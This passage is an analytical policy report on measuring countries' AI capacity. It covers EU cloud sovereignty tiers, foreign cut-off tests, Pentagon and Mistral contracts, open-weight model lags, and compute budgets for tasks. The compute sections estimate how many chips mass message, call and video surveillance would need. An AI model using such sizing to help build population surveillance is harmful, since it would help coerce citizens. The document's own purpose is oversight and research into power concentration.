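The EU rules in force deal mostly with data and planning. The General Data Protection Regulation limits when companies may give personal data to foreign authorities. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to plan how they would leave a critical technology supplier. Neither law can make an American company keep serving a European customer against a US order. France has a stricter national standard, SecNumCloud, which S3NS and Bleu were set up to meet.

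The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on June 3, would go further but is not yet law. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) says the EU aims to adopt it in late 2027. The proposal's four tiers, or assurance levels, would apply to cloud and AI services that public bodies buy, and Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarizes them:

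1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The provider can demonstrate independence from non-EU countries.
3. The service meets EU requirements on ownership, control and staff.
4. The supply chain is fully transparent and controlled, with no interference from outside the EU.

Meeting Level 1 is almost no evidence that a service is protected from a foreign cut-off, because an ordinary American cloud region in Frankfurt could meet it. Level 2 would be more useful if regulators required providers to demonstrate that the service keeps running on its own, which a legal opinion would not show. Private companies could ignore the levels unless lawmakers extend them. For innovative cloud and AI purchases, the proposal would give bidders up to 15 of 120 points for "European added value", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.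 That could decide a close contest but would rarely overcome a large difference in price or quality.

### The disconnection test

A researcher can compare these arrangements by asking which functions would still work one day, one month and one year after the provider withdrew. The functions should include logging in, reading stored data, running the current model, starting new jobs, fixing security flaws, replacing broken chips and obtaining a newer model. The researcher should assess each function separately, because a site might answer queries for months after it can no longer train models.

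The researcher also has to specify which companies withdraw. If only Microsoft withdraws, a customer can move to Amazon, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to. If the US government orders every American company to withdraw, that option disappears, along with Nvidia's support. These are separate tests, and a country could easily pass the first and fail the second.

The best evidence is a drill in which the operator disconnects the site from the provider and records what fails. Without a drill, the researcher can look at where the login system runs, who holds the encryption keys, when software licenses expire and how many spare parts are in stock. Software that must contact its vendor every 30 days would pass a one-day drill but could fail soon after the first month.

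If every American supplier withdrew at once, the designs would probably perform roughly like this:

| Design | One day | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary foreign-run region | Little or nothing | Whatever the host has rebuilt | Rebuilt systems on old chips |
| Local subsidiary | Most functions, if its staff keep it running | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Local operator, licensed software | Most functions | Most, with some flaws unfixed | Depends on licenses and spare parts |
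| Disconnected installation | Everything on site | Everything, unless a license expires | The same models on aging chips |
| Fully domestic stack | Everything | Everything | Everything |

These entries are predictions, and results from a drill or a real cut-off should replace them. Analysts can still combine them with the chip counts. For example, a country might have 100,000 H100e, with 70,000 run by American companies, 20,000 run by a local operator on licensed software, and 10,000 run by the army in a disconnected installation. One day after a full withdrawal, about 30,000 would still be working. The army's share of working compute would have risen from 10% to 33%, although it had gained no chips. If the local operator's software failed later in the year, the army would have all the compute that still worked.

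According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the buyers of disconnected systems are mostly in defense, national security and critical infrastructure. A foreign cut-off could therefore do the most harm to universities, newspapers and private companies, while the security services carried on. The test results should show which groups keep their compute, as well as how much the country keeps overall.

### Cut-off power as a restraint

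A country is vulnerable when a foreign provider can cut off a service it uses, since a hospital or an elected government can lose that service because of a dispute it has no part in. But people who fear their own government may hope that a foreign supplier would refuse to help that government track its opponents.

The Unit 8200 case gives this hope some support. Microsoft, a foreign provider, withdrew services over mass surveillance, and Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) describes a joint letter from rights groups that urged it to suspend more of its business with the Israeli military. But journalists revealed the surveillance, Microsoft took weeks to act, and the customer had time to move its data. A leader planning a quick seizure of power might need the system for only a few days. A provider could restrain such a leader only if it noticed the misuse quickly and was willing to lose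 the customer, and if the customer had no alternative.

The restraint also depends on the interests of whoever can cut off the service. The US sanctions on Khan targeted a prosecutor whose job is to bring cases against people accused of atrocities, including officials. A foreign government could just as well protect a friendly autocrat by leaving the service on, or cut off the autocrat's opponents.

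Leaders can also escape this restraint by buying AI systems that run on their own premises. CSET describes how the Chinese developer Zhipu AI markets "sovereign" models to foreign governments together with on-premises hardware. The buyers still depend on Chinese technology, but Zhipu would find it hard to switch off a disconnected system remotely. Governments have ordinary reasons to want such a system, especially since the June order, but it is still worth recording when a security ministry moves its AI from a foreign cloud to its own premises.

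## Recording frontier developers and government contracts

A ministry that runs AI on its own premises still has to get a model from somewhere. If a domestic developer can supply one, the government doesn't need a foreign supplier and can also put pressure on the developer. The next step is to record which developers a country hosts and on what terms its government uses their models.

### When a developer counts as frontier

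An analyst can judge a developer by its best model's score on capability tests, by how many months that model is behind the leading model, or by the compute used to train it. Epoch AI publishes data on all three. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

The table applies several rules to the data for the end of 2025. The French column uses Mistral Medium 3, which the Paris company Mistral released in May 2025. The British column depends on whether Google DeepMind counts as British.

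| Rule | US | China | France | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the top-scoring model | Yes | No | No | If DeepMind counts |
| Within 10 points of the top score | Yes | Yes, 9 behind | No, 19 behind | If DeepMind counts |
| At most 12 months behind at release | Yes | Usually | Probably, 8 behind | If DeepMind counts |
| At most 6 months behind at release | Yes | Sometimes | No | If DeepMind counts |
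| Used over 10²⁵ FLOP in training | Yes | Probably | No estimate | No estimate |

A model's lag is the number of months between the leading model first reaching its score and its own release. Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9, a level OpenAI's o1-mini had passed eight months earlier. But the low end of Epoch AI's interval for the Mistral score is 124.9, which GPT-4 had passed in March 2023, and at that score Mistral would have been 26 months behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

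Dividing a gap in points by the yearly rate of progress is a quicker but less reliable way to convert it to time, because the rate changes. Epoch AI measured progress of 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. At that rate, an eight-point gap equals about seven months. In 2026, however, an eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models equaled only four months, according to Epoch AI.

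Training compute is the weakest criterion. xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, nearly 90 times as much as DeepSeek used for R1, yet the two models scored almost the same. A minimum of 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, would leave out R1. China would still qualify through Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, but Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for that model speculative. Epoch AI has no estimate for Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5.

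Which developers count as frontier also depends on the choice of tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but beat Fable 5 on only 12. An independent index ranked K3 third in the world, so whether China had a frontier developer that month depends on whether the rule counts the top three or only first place.

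Months behind is the best of these measures because it keeps its meaning as scores rise, provided the analyst gives the date and the interval. But it is a poor guide to power inside a country. For example, a French ministry with sole use of a Mistral model would have no capability advantage over citizens who can subscribe to stronger American models.

### Where a developer is

Epoch AI states that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States. But it codes Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 3 Pro had the top score at the end of 2025, as both American and British. Recording four facts separately avoids having to choose:

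| Fact | Google DeepMind | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | London | British courts and regulators can give the managers orders |
| Research staff | Britain, the US and elsewhere | They can refuse work, or leave and build a rival |
| Weight storage | Not public | Whoever holds the servers may be able to copy or delete the model |
| Ownership | Alphabet, in California | The owner can replace the managers or move the work |

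Every data center that runs a model needs a copy of its weights (the trained parameters), so the entry for weight storage should list locations. If the British government took over a developer's London offices, it might find many of the researchers but no working model. Another country might host a copy of the weights but have nobody who knows how to improve them.

A frontier developer's owner can change even when nothing else about the developer does. By February 2026, xAI was a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, a large defense contractor, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026).

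### Models kept inside the laboratory

All these scores describe models that outsiders can test. OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, and customers could first use it through its programming interface (API) on April 16, 2025. For almost four months, some people at OpenAI had a stronger model than its customers, though the version it released may have differed from the one it announced. That delay is more than half the average gap between the United States and China.

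Some selected customers may also have more access than the public but less than staff, such as the "trusted partners" who got Mythos 5 back before anyone else. An analyst should record the best model available to each group, how many people can run it, and how much compute they may use. For staff, the analyst should also record whether anyone logs their requests and whether they can use versions without safety training.

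Few of these facts are public. One indirect sign is how heavily laboratories use their own tools. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 finding that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. This is good evidence that internal use is growing, but it does not show how capable the internal models are or who decides what they do.

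Internal access may matter more than public access for a seizure of power. An executive can use an unreleased model without a contract, and no outside supplier can refuse. Rivals may not know the model exists. Officials may know more than the public, since the Pentagon's contracts with laboratories include plans for help in understanding the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models", as quoted by the AI Now Institute. Advance knowledge of a model and the ability to run it need separate entries. Where nothing is known about a laboratory's internal models, its best public model gives a lower bound on what it has.

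### Ceilings and commitments

The Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the government may pay, and the amount it has obligated, or legally committed, can be far less. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists $1,999,998 obligated for each of the three July agreements, and the Pentagon initially obligated the same amount for OpenAI's. The initial obligations total about $8 million, against combined ceilings of $800 million.

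Later records can be just as misleading. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of federal data on the OpenAI agreement, gives its potential value as $1,999,999, a hundredth of the announced ceiling. By March 2026, that value had risen to $2,000,000 and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. HigherGov's entry for the Anthropic agreement, *HQ08832590014*, dates from August 2025, so it cannot show any later payments.

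A search of the July notices for "xAI" would find nothing because the third agreement went to AIQ Phase LLC. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) named xAI among the recipients, so AIQ Phase must be the company through which xAI contracts. Ithildin, an anonymous website, also traces AIQ Phase's registered address to an xAI office. Analysts should match contractors by registration number and parent company as well as by name.

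### Who can change the terms

The 2025 agreements were for prototypes. In 2026 the Pentagon negotiated new terms for running models on its classified networks. The table compares two of OpenAI's agreements, Google's, and a French one.

| Field | OpenAI, June 2025 | OpenAI, February 2026 | Google, April 2026 | Mistral, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $200 million | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
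| Committed at signing | $1,999,998 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agency | Pentagon's AI office | Pentagon, except its intelligence agencies | Pentagon | French armed forces ministry |
| Model version | Unknown | Unknown | Gemini, version unknown | Unknown |
| Systems | Unknown | Classified, cloud only | Classified | France's own infrastructure |
| Use limits | OpenAI's usage policies | Lawful uses, with limits on surveillance and weapons | Lawful uses, with weaker wording on both | Unknown |
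| Who can change the safeguards | OpenAI | OpenAI | Google, which must do so on request | Unknown |
| Can the provider see use? | Unknown | Yes, by its own account | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can the provider stop use? | Unknown | Yes, if the Pentagon breaks the terms | No veto over lawful decisions | Unknown |

In 2025 the Pentagon's use had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies, which the company writes itself, while the 2026 limits are in the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says these limits refer to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not loosen them. The published contract wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for one policy, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, but it also allows such weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy" does not require human control. The Pentagon writes Department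 policy, and a president can replace the executive order on intelligence that the contract cites.

OpenAI's technical safeguards may therefore matter more than its contract. OpenAI says it runs the safety software itself, keeps the models in the cloud and involves staff with security clearances, and that this lets it check that the Pentagon respects the limits. An analyst should label this as the company's own description until an outsider confirms it.

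Google has less power over its models. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. According to PYMNTS, the contract says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational". The OpenAI and Google agreements would look the same in a dataset that recorded only whether a contract mentions surveillance.

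Even an official document may not settle what the parties agreed. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. One document contains a clause under which OpenAI would provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The dataset should therefore record the clause as "disputed".

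France's agreement with Mistral lasts three years, according to Army Recognition. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) reports that it covers the armed forces and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, and that one defense AI agency oversees it. Because the models run on French infrastructure, Mistral may be unable to see or stop their use, depending on who administers the servers. A civilian agreement, the French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), is more specific about the model. It names Mistral Medium and sets a test period that ends in June 2026. Even this entry is incomplete, because Mistral has used that name for more than one version.

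In May 2026 the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. It was unclear which of them already had permission to operate on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), so signed agreements and actual use need separate fields. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, according to an official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). With several suppliers, the government loses little if one refuses a request, so the number of working alternatives is as important as any single contract's terms.

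### What contracts miss

Some purchases are secret. SpaceX and xAI's entry in a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms became public because people familiar with it talked to Bloomberg. The Brennan Center finds that even basic facts about the Pentagon's AI systems are often hidden from Congress. Other arrangements may involve no purchase. For example, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures.

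Governments also buy models through other companies. Anthropic's models first reached the Pentagon's classified work through the software company Palantir. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reports that Microsoft's cloud version of OpenAI's models had approval for the highest classification level months before OpenAI signed its own agreement. Searching for the developer's name alone would miss both routes.

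Spending records also understate access when developers charge governments little or nothing. The GSA (2025), the US government's purchasing agency, announced an offer of Claude to all three branches of government for $1. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced free licenses for every level of government, down from $15 per user per month. A million licenses would have cost $180 million a year at the old price, but under this agreement they would add nothing to recorded license spending.

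Officials can also buy ordinary subscriptions. One told Vincent that Claude did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. Contract records will not show how common this is, but staff surveys might.

Personal ties are even harder to record. The journalist Poulson notes that OpenAI recruited a former head of US Cyber Command before it won a $3.5 million contract with the command. In 2025 Elon Musk ran xAI while taking part in the Department of Government Efficiency, which was cutting federal contracts. Blumenthal (2025), writing for a Senate subcommittee, warned that the two roles could give xAI an advantage over competitors. A former Pentagon employee who helped plan the 2025 agreements told NBC News that nobody had discussed including xAI before he left that March.

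This could be favoritism, but it could also reflect the quality of xAI's model. xAI released Grok 4, which scored slightly above o3 on the ECI, five days before the July notices. Musk and President Trump had also fallen out in June, when Trump threatened to cancel all of Musk's government contracts, according to Fortune (2025). An entry for a personal tie should give the people, their roles and the dates, and leave the reason for the contract blank unless there is direct evidence of it.

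## Choosing between training and inference compute

A contract may give a ministry a model, but the ministry also needs chips to run it, and the number depends on the job. Training determines what a model can do, such as finding flaws in an opponent's software. The chips available for inference then limit how much work it can do, such as how many messages it can read, how many benefit claims it can decide, or how many agents (copies that carry out long tasks on their own) can run at once.

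Inference compute is usually the quantity to count when measuring a group's ability to coerce or administer a population, because a group that already has a good enough model needs no training compute. Training compute matters more when the group wants a capability that nobody will supply.

Training and inference compute overlap in practice. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success, and much of that computing is inference. An analyst should therefore classify compute by its purpose, counting it as training when a model is run to improve the next one and as inference when it is run for a task such as reading citizens' mail.

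### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* explorer, launched in September 2026, is the best source on how much compute developers use, though it covers only American developers so far. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 996,000 for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceX's AI developer.

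The clearest figures are for OpenAI, which used roughly 900,000 H100e, half of its 2025 compute, for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The share was higher in 2024. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. The figures for Google DeepMind are much weaker because Epoch AI had to guess DeepMind's share of Google's compute and thinks it could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

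AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments, synthetic training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and training compute spending in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6% over slightly later periods. A government starting its own program should therefore expect to spend a total of four to ten times the cost of the final run. It might save some of this by copying methods others have tested, but three companies are too few to show how much.

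### From a task to a number of chips

Models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Processing a token takes about two operations for every active parameter, meaning every parameter the model uses for that token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. The number of chips a task needs is then:

H100s = (tokens per day × 2 × active parameters) ÷ (10¹⁵ × utilization × 86,400)

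The 10¹⁵ is the H100's rated speed in operations per second on 16-bit numbers, rounded up slightly, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Utilization is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve. Using 8-bit numbers would halve every result. The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the text before it, which grows with the length of the text.

| | Reading messages | Running 500,000 agents | Training a frontier model |
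|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 25 billion | 5 trillion | Not used |
| Active parameters | 30 billion | 100 billion | Not used |
| Operations | 1.5 × 10²¹ a day | 10²⁴ a day | 5 × 10²⁶ in total |
| Utilization | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| **H100s needed** | **43** | **116,000** | **100,000 for 145 days** |
| With a tenth of the operations | 4 or 5 | 11,600 | 10,000 for 145 days |
| With ten times the operations | 430 | 1.16 million | 1 million for 145 days |

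A tenfold error in the number of tokens or parameters changes the inference results tenfold. Utilization has less room to rise because it cannot exceed 100%, but a tenfold fall would require ten times as many chips. The agents need about 2,700 times as many chips as the messages, so they would still need more even if three tenfold errors had all inflated the difference.

### Reading, listening and watching

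The 25 billion tokens could come from 50 million people who each send ten messages a day, averaging 50 tokens per message. Six ordinary eight-chip servers could process them all. The 40% utilization is reasonable if the model only gives each message a short label, because chips process incoming text efficiently. Writing a paragraph about every message would require many more servers.

Israel's Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that lost some of its Microsoft services, is an example of surveillance on this scale. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes a system that collected Palestinians' text messages and rated how dangerous each message was. The unit's own servers could hold the phone calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. Sources described the goal of the move to Microsoft's cloud as "a million calls an hour". Microsoft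 said it did not know about the surveillance, and the Israeli military denied that Microsoft stored or processed its data.

If each call lasted three minutes at 150 words a minute, a million calls an hour would produce about 14 billion tokens a day. After other software transcribed the calls, about 25 H100s could process the transcripts with the same 30-billion-parameter model. According to leaked documents, the Israeli military's data on Microsoft's Dutch servers totaled 11,500 terabytes, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. If all of it were calls, 43 H100s could process the transcripts in a little over three months. Storage was the bottleneck for Unit 8200, and a count of its AI chips would have revealed very little about its surveillance.

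Video takes far more compute. The podcaster Patel (2026) estimated in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that having AI watch all 100 million security cameras in the United States would cost $30 billion a year. The estimate assumes one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. Processing the resulting 864 trillion tokens a day would take 1.5 million H100s, with the model and utilization assumed for messages. OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was only slightly larger. The cost and chip estimates are consistent, since $30 billion a year for 1.5 million H100s is about $2.30 per chip-hour, a normal rental price.

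A government could cut this cost tenfold by checking each camera every 100 seconds, or by watching only a tenth of the cameras. It could also wait, because Patel expects the cost of a given level of AI capability to keep falling tenfold a year. At that rate, the bill would be $300 million in two years, so any threshold for surveillance compute needs to state the date it applies to.

The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of model. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) priced the analysis of a month of video from a small town's 100 cameras, using models as expensive as GPT-4, and concluded that such analysis was infeasible at large scale for most organizations. At Patel's price and frame rate, analyzing the same video would cost about $2,600.

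### Replacing officials

Agents need a lot of compute because each one reads files, plans, writes drafts and checks its own work. The assumption of 10 million tokens per agent per day is fairly high. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens on software tasks that would fill a person's eight-hour day. At 800,000 tokens a day each, 500,000 agents would need about 9,300 H100s instead of 116,000.

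The assumed model may be too small, however. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, and a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses about 800 billion for the largest models of 2026. A model with 800 billion would raise the requirement to about 930,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's own calculation offers a check on the whole method. It estimated that OpenAI's 480,000 H100e of inference compute could run 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million. At that rate, 500,000 workers would need about 34,000 H100e, with a range of 800 to 600,000. The 116,000 H100e estimate is well inside this range, but the range is too wide for this to be a strong check.

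Data on actual use give a similar result. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million per person per day. If 500,000 officials used a model with 100 billion active parameters as heavily, they would need 68,000 H100s at 40% utilization or 272,000 at 10%. The true requirement could be lower, because most of Meta's tokens were probably input, some of it repeated, and chips can reuse earlier work on repeated text.

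Meta's employees were still doing their jobs, so this shows the compute needed to assist officials, not replace them. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). A government with 116,000 H100s might therefore be able to run half a million agents without being able to replace as many officials. It could replace some officials sooner if it cared less about mistakes, for example in deciding whose benefits to stop.

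### Training a frontier model

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about the size of the one that produced Grok 4 in 2025, the largest in Epoch AI's published estimates. A length of 145 days is also realistic, since Epoch AI assumed 90 to 165 days for one of OpenAI's runs. But 40% utilization may be optimistic. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on Nvidia's H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. At those rates the run would take 165 to 387 days.

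The largest training runs are probably bigger now. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the leading models of 2026, which would take 260,000 H100s running for the same 145 days. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 to December 2026 gives roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or a million H100s for 145 days. The table's calculation therefore describes a frontier run from 2025, and its tenfold test is closer to what a frontier run would need today.

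### Setting a threshold

Someone assessing whether a ministry's chips are dangerous has to specify the task before choosing a number. For example, the US limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, about 758 H100s, is meant to prevent advanced training. With that many chips, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 52 years, and one the size of DeepSeek R1's would take about five months. The same chips could process 17 times the daily messages in the first calculation.

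A threshold of 10,000 H100s for reporting government clusters would cover an attempt to automate a large civil service but not a system that reads everyone's messages. Lowering it to 40 would cover that system, but also many universities and hospitals. To detect text surveillance, it makes more sense to look for the interception equipment and the data.

### Chips that can switch and chips that cannot

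An operator can move an H100 from training to inference by loading different software, so a developer's research compute is also a reserve for inference. At the rate in the second calculation, OpenAI's 900,000 H100e of research and training compute could run about 3.9 million agents without reducing the compute that serves customers, so outsiders might not notice. A parent company can also draw on chips used by its other businesses. Epoch AI estimates that about half of Meta's working AI chips served advertising and recommendations at the end of 2025, and Meta could reassign many of them.

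Some inference capacity is harder to switch to training or research. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI points out that the developers may be unable to shift that compute to research. Chips spread over several sites also suit inference better than training. Manufacturers have begun to make chips mainly for inference, and *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) gives Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an example of this growing specialization. Counting inference chips at their rated speed would overstate how much training a country could do.

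During inference, a chip can read many tokens at once, so its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it reads. Writing can be limited by memory speed instead, because the chip writes one token at a time for each user and must fetch the model's active parameters and the stored conversation data from memory for every token. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay from the venture capital firm Wing, a chip serving only a few users does one or two operations for each byte it fetches, though it is designed to do 200 to 300. Serving many users together lets them share each fetch of the parameters, but each user's conversation data still takes up memory.

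Long inputs greatly increase the compute needed for inference. Epoch AI modeled Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, running on all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025. Together the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. The 500,000 agents would generate 58 million tokens a second if all their tokens were output. Counting each chip as 2.5 H100e, that would take about 25,000 H100e with short requests and 980,000 with long ones. The length of the files agents work on can therefore matter as much as any assumption in the original formula.

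Tests on real hardware avoid some of these assumptions. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, averaging about 27,000 input tokens per request, and measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at a given speed. Racks that link many chips closely did better than single servers. An analyst who knows a site's power and equipment can estimate how many agents the site could run more accurately from a result like this than from its total H100e. The benchmark's megawatts cover only the chips and their memory, so the analyst first has to subtract cooling and other overheads from the site's power.

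### Data and staff

A model cannot read messages that the government has not collected or cannot decrypt, and it cannot arrest anyone. If a model flagged one in a thousand of the 500 million daily messages in the first calculation, it would produce 500,000 alerts a day. Checking them all would take 2,500 officers, each reviewing 200 a day. Flagging one in ten thousand would cut the staff to 250, and a second model could reduce it further, but someone would still have to question or detain the people flagged. Patel argues that a staff shortage has been the main limit on mass surveillance in the United States. AI removes much of that limit for reading messages but very little of it for making arrests.

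OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) indicates roughly how many people such work can still require. OpenAI banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local hardware. The staff also forged documents and filed abusive complaints about dissidents' accounts. OpenAI's evidence comes mainly from what the user typed, though its investigators found online activity that matched some of the tactics. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the group apparently went ahead without its help.

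## Allowing for open-weight models

The staff in those police reports had AI models running on their own hardware, so ChatGPT's refusal may not have hindered them much. Anyone can do something similar with an open-weight model. This is a problem for every measure described so far, because a country with few chips and no developer might still have access to strong AI. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that open models have made it pointless to debate who should get Anthropic's most capable models for cyberattack and defense.

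### The case that chips and developers hardly matter

In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights and sells access. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the first day a public closed model matched each open model's score. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the score of the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

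A single server can hold a model with a trillion parameters. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the model needs about 500 GB, and a server with eight 80 GB chips, such as H100s, has 640 GB. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At four bits it needs about 1,500 GB, which takes three of these servers.

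| Model | Parameters | Size at four bits | Servers needed | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1 | 140 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 1 | 90 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 2 | 480 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | 3 | 420 GB |

The memory left over has to hold the data for every conversation in progress. If a long conversation took 10 GB, the server in the first row could handle 14 at once. Storing a model at four bits can make it slightly worse, so a score measured at higher precision may overstate how well the model performs on the server.

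Renting three servers, which contain 24 chips in total, would cost about $1,300 a day at the price of $2.30 per chip-hour used earlier. A newspaper, a university or an opposition party could afford that. A home computer can run a smaller model, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

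Three months is near the low end of the estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. The top open model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (Z.ai), with a score of 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. The cyber gap may also have changed since, because Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights.

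The gap also depends on how long the task is. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

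Small differences in reliability add up over a long task, which may explain part of this. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete 32 steps in a row 52% of the time, compared with 19% for one that gets each step right 95% of the time. AISI treats its result for long attacks as weaker evidence because it used few simulated networks.

Open models sometimes lag less in cybersecurity than they do overall. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2 was similar to a model from December 2025 in overall capabilities and to one from February 2026 in cyber capabilities. That makes it about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. Early assessments can be more favorable. When GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it matched the agentic capabilities of models like Anthropic's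 Opus 4.8, but CAISI rated it below Opus 4.8 in cyber.

The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulations that resampled the test results. This gave an average lag of four months. Requiring the open model's score itself to be higher raised the lag to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months before. K2.6 is at least five months behind by score alone, but its interval of 148 to 159 is wide enough that the 5% rule might count the two models as level.

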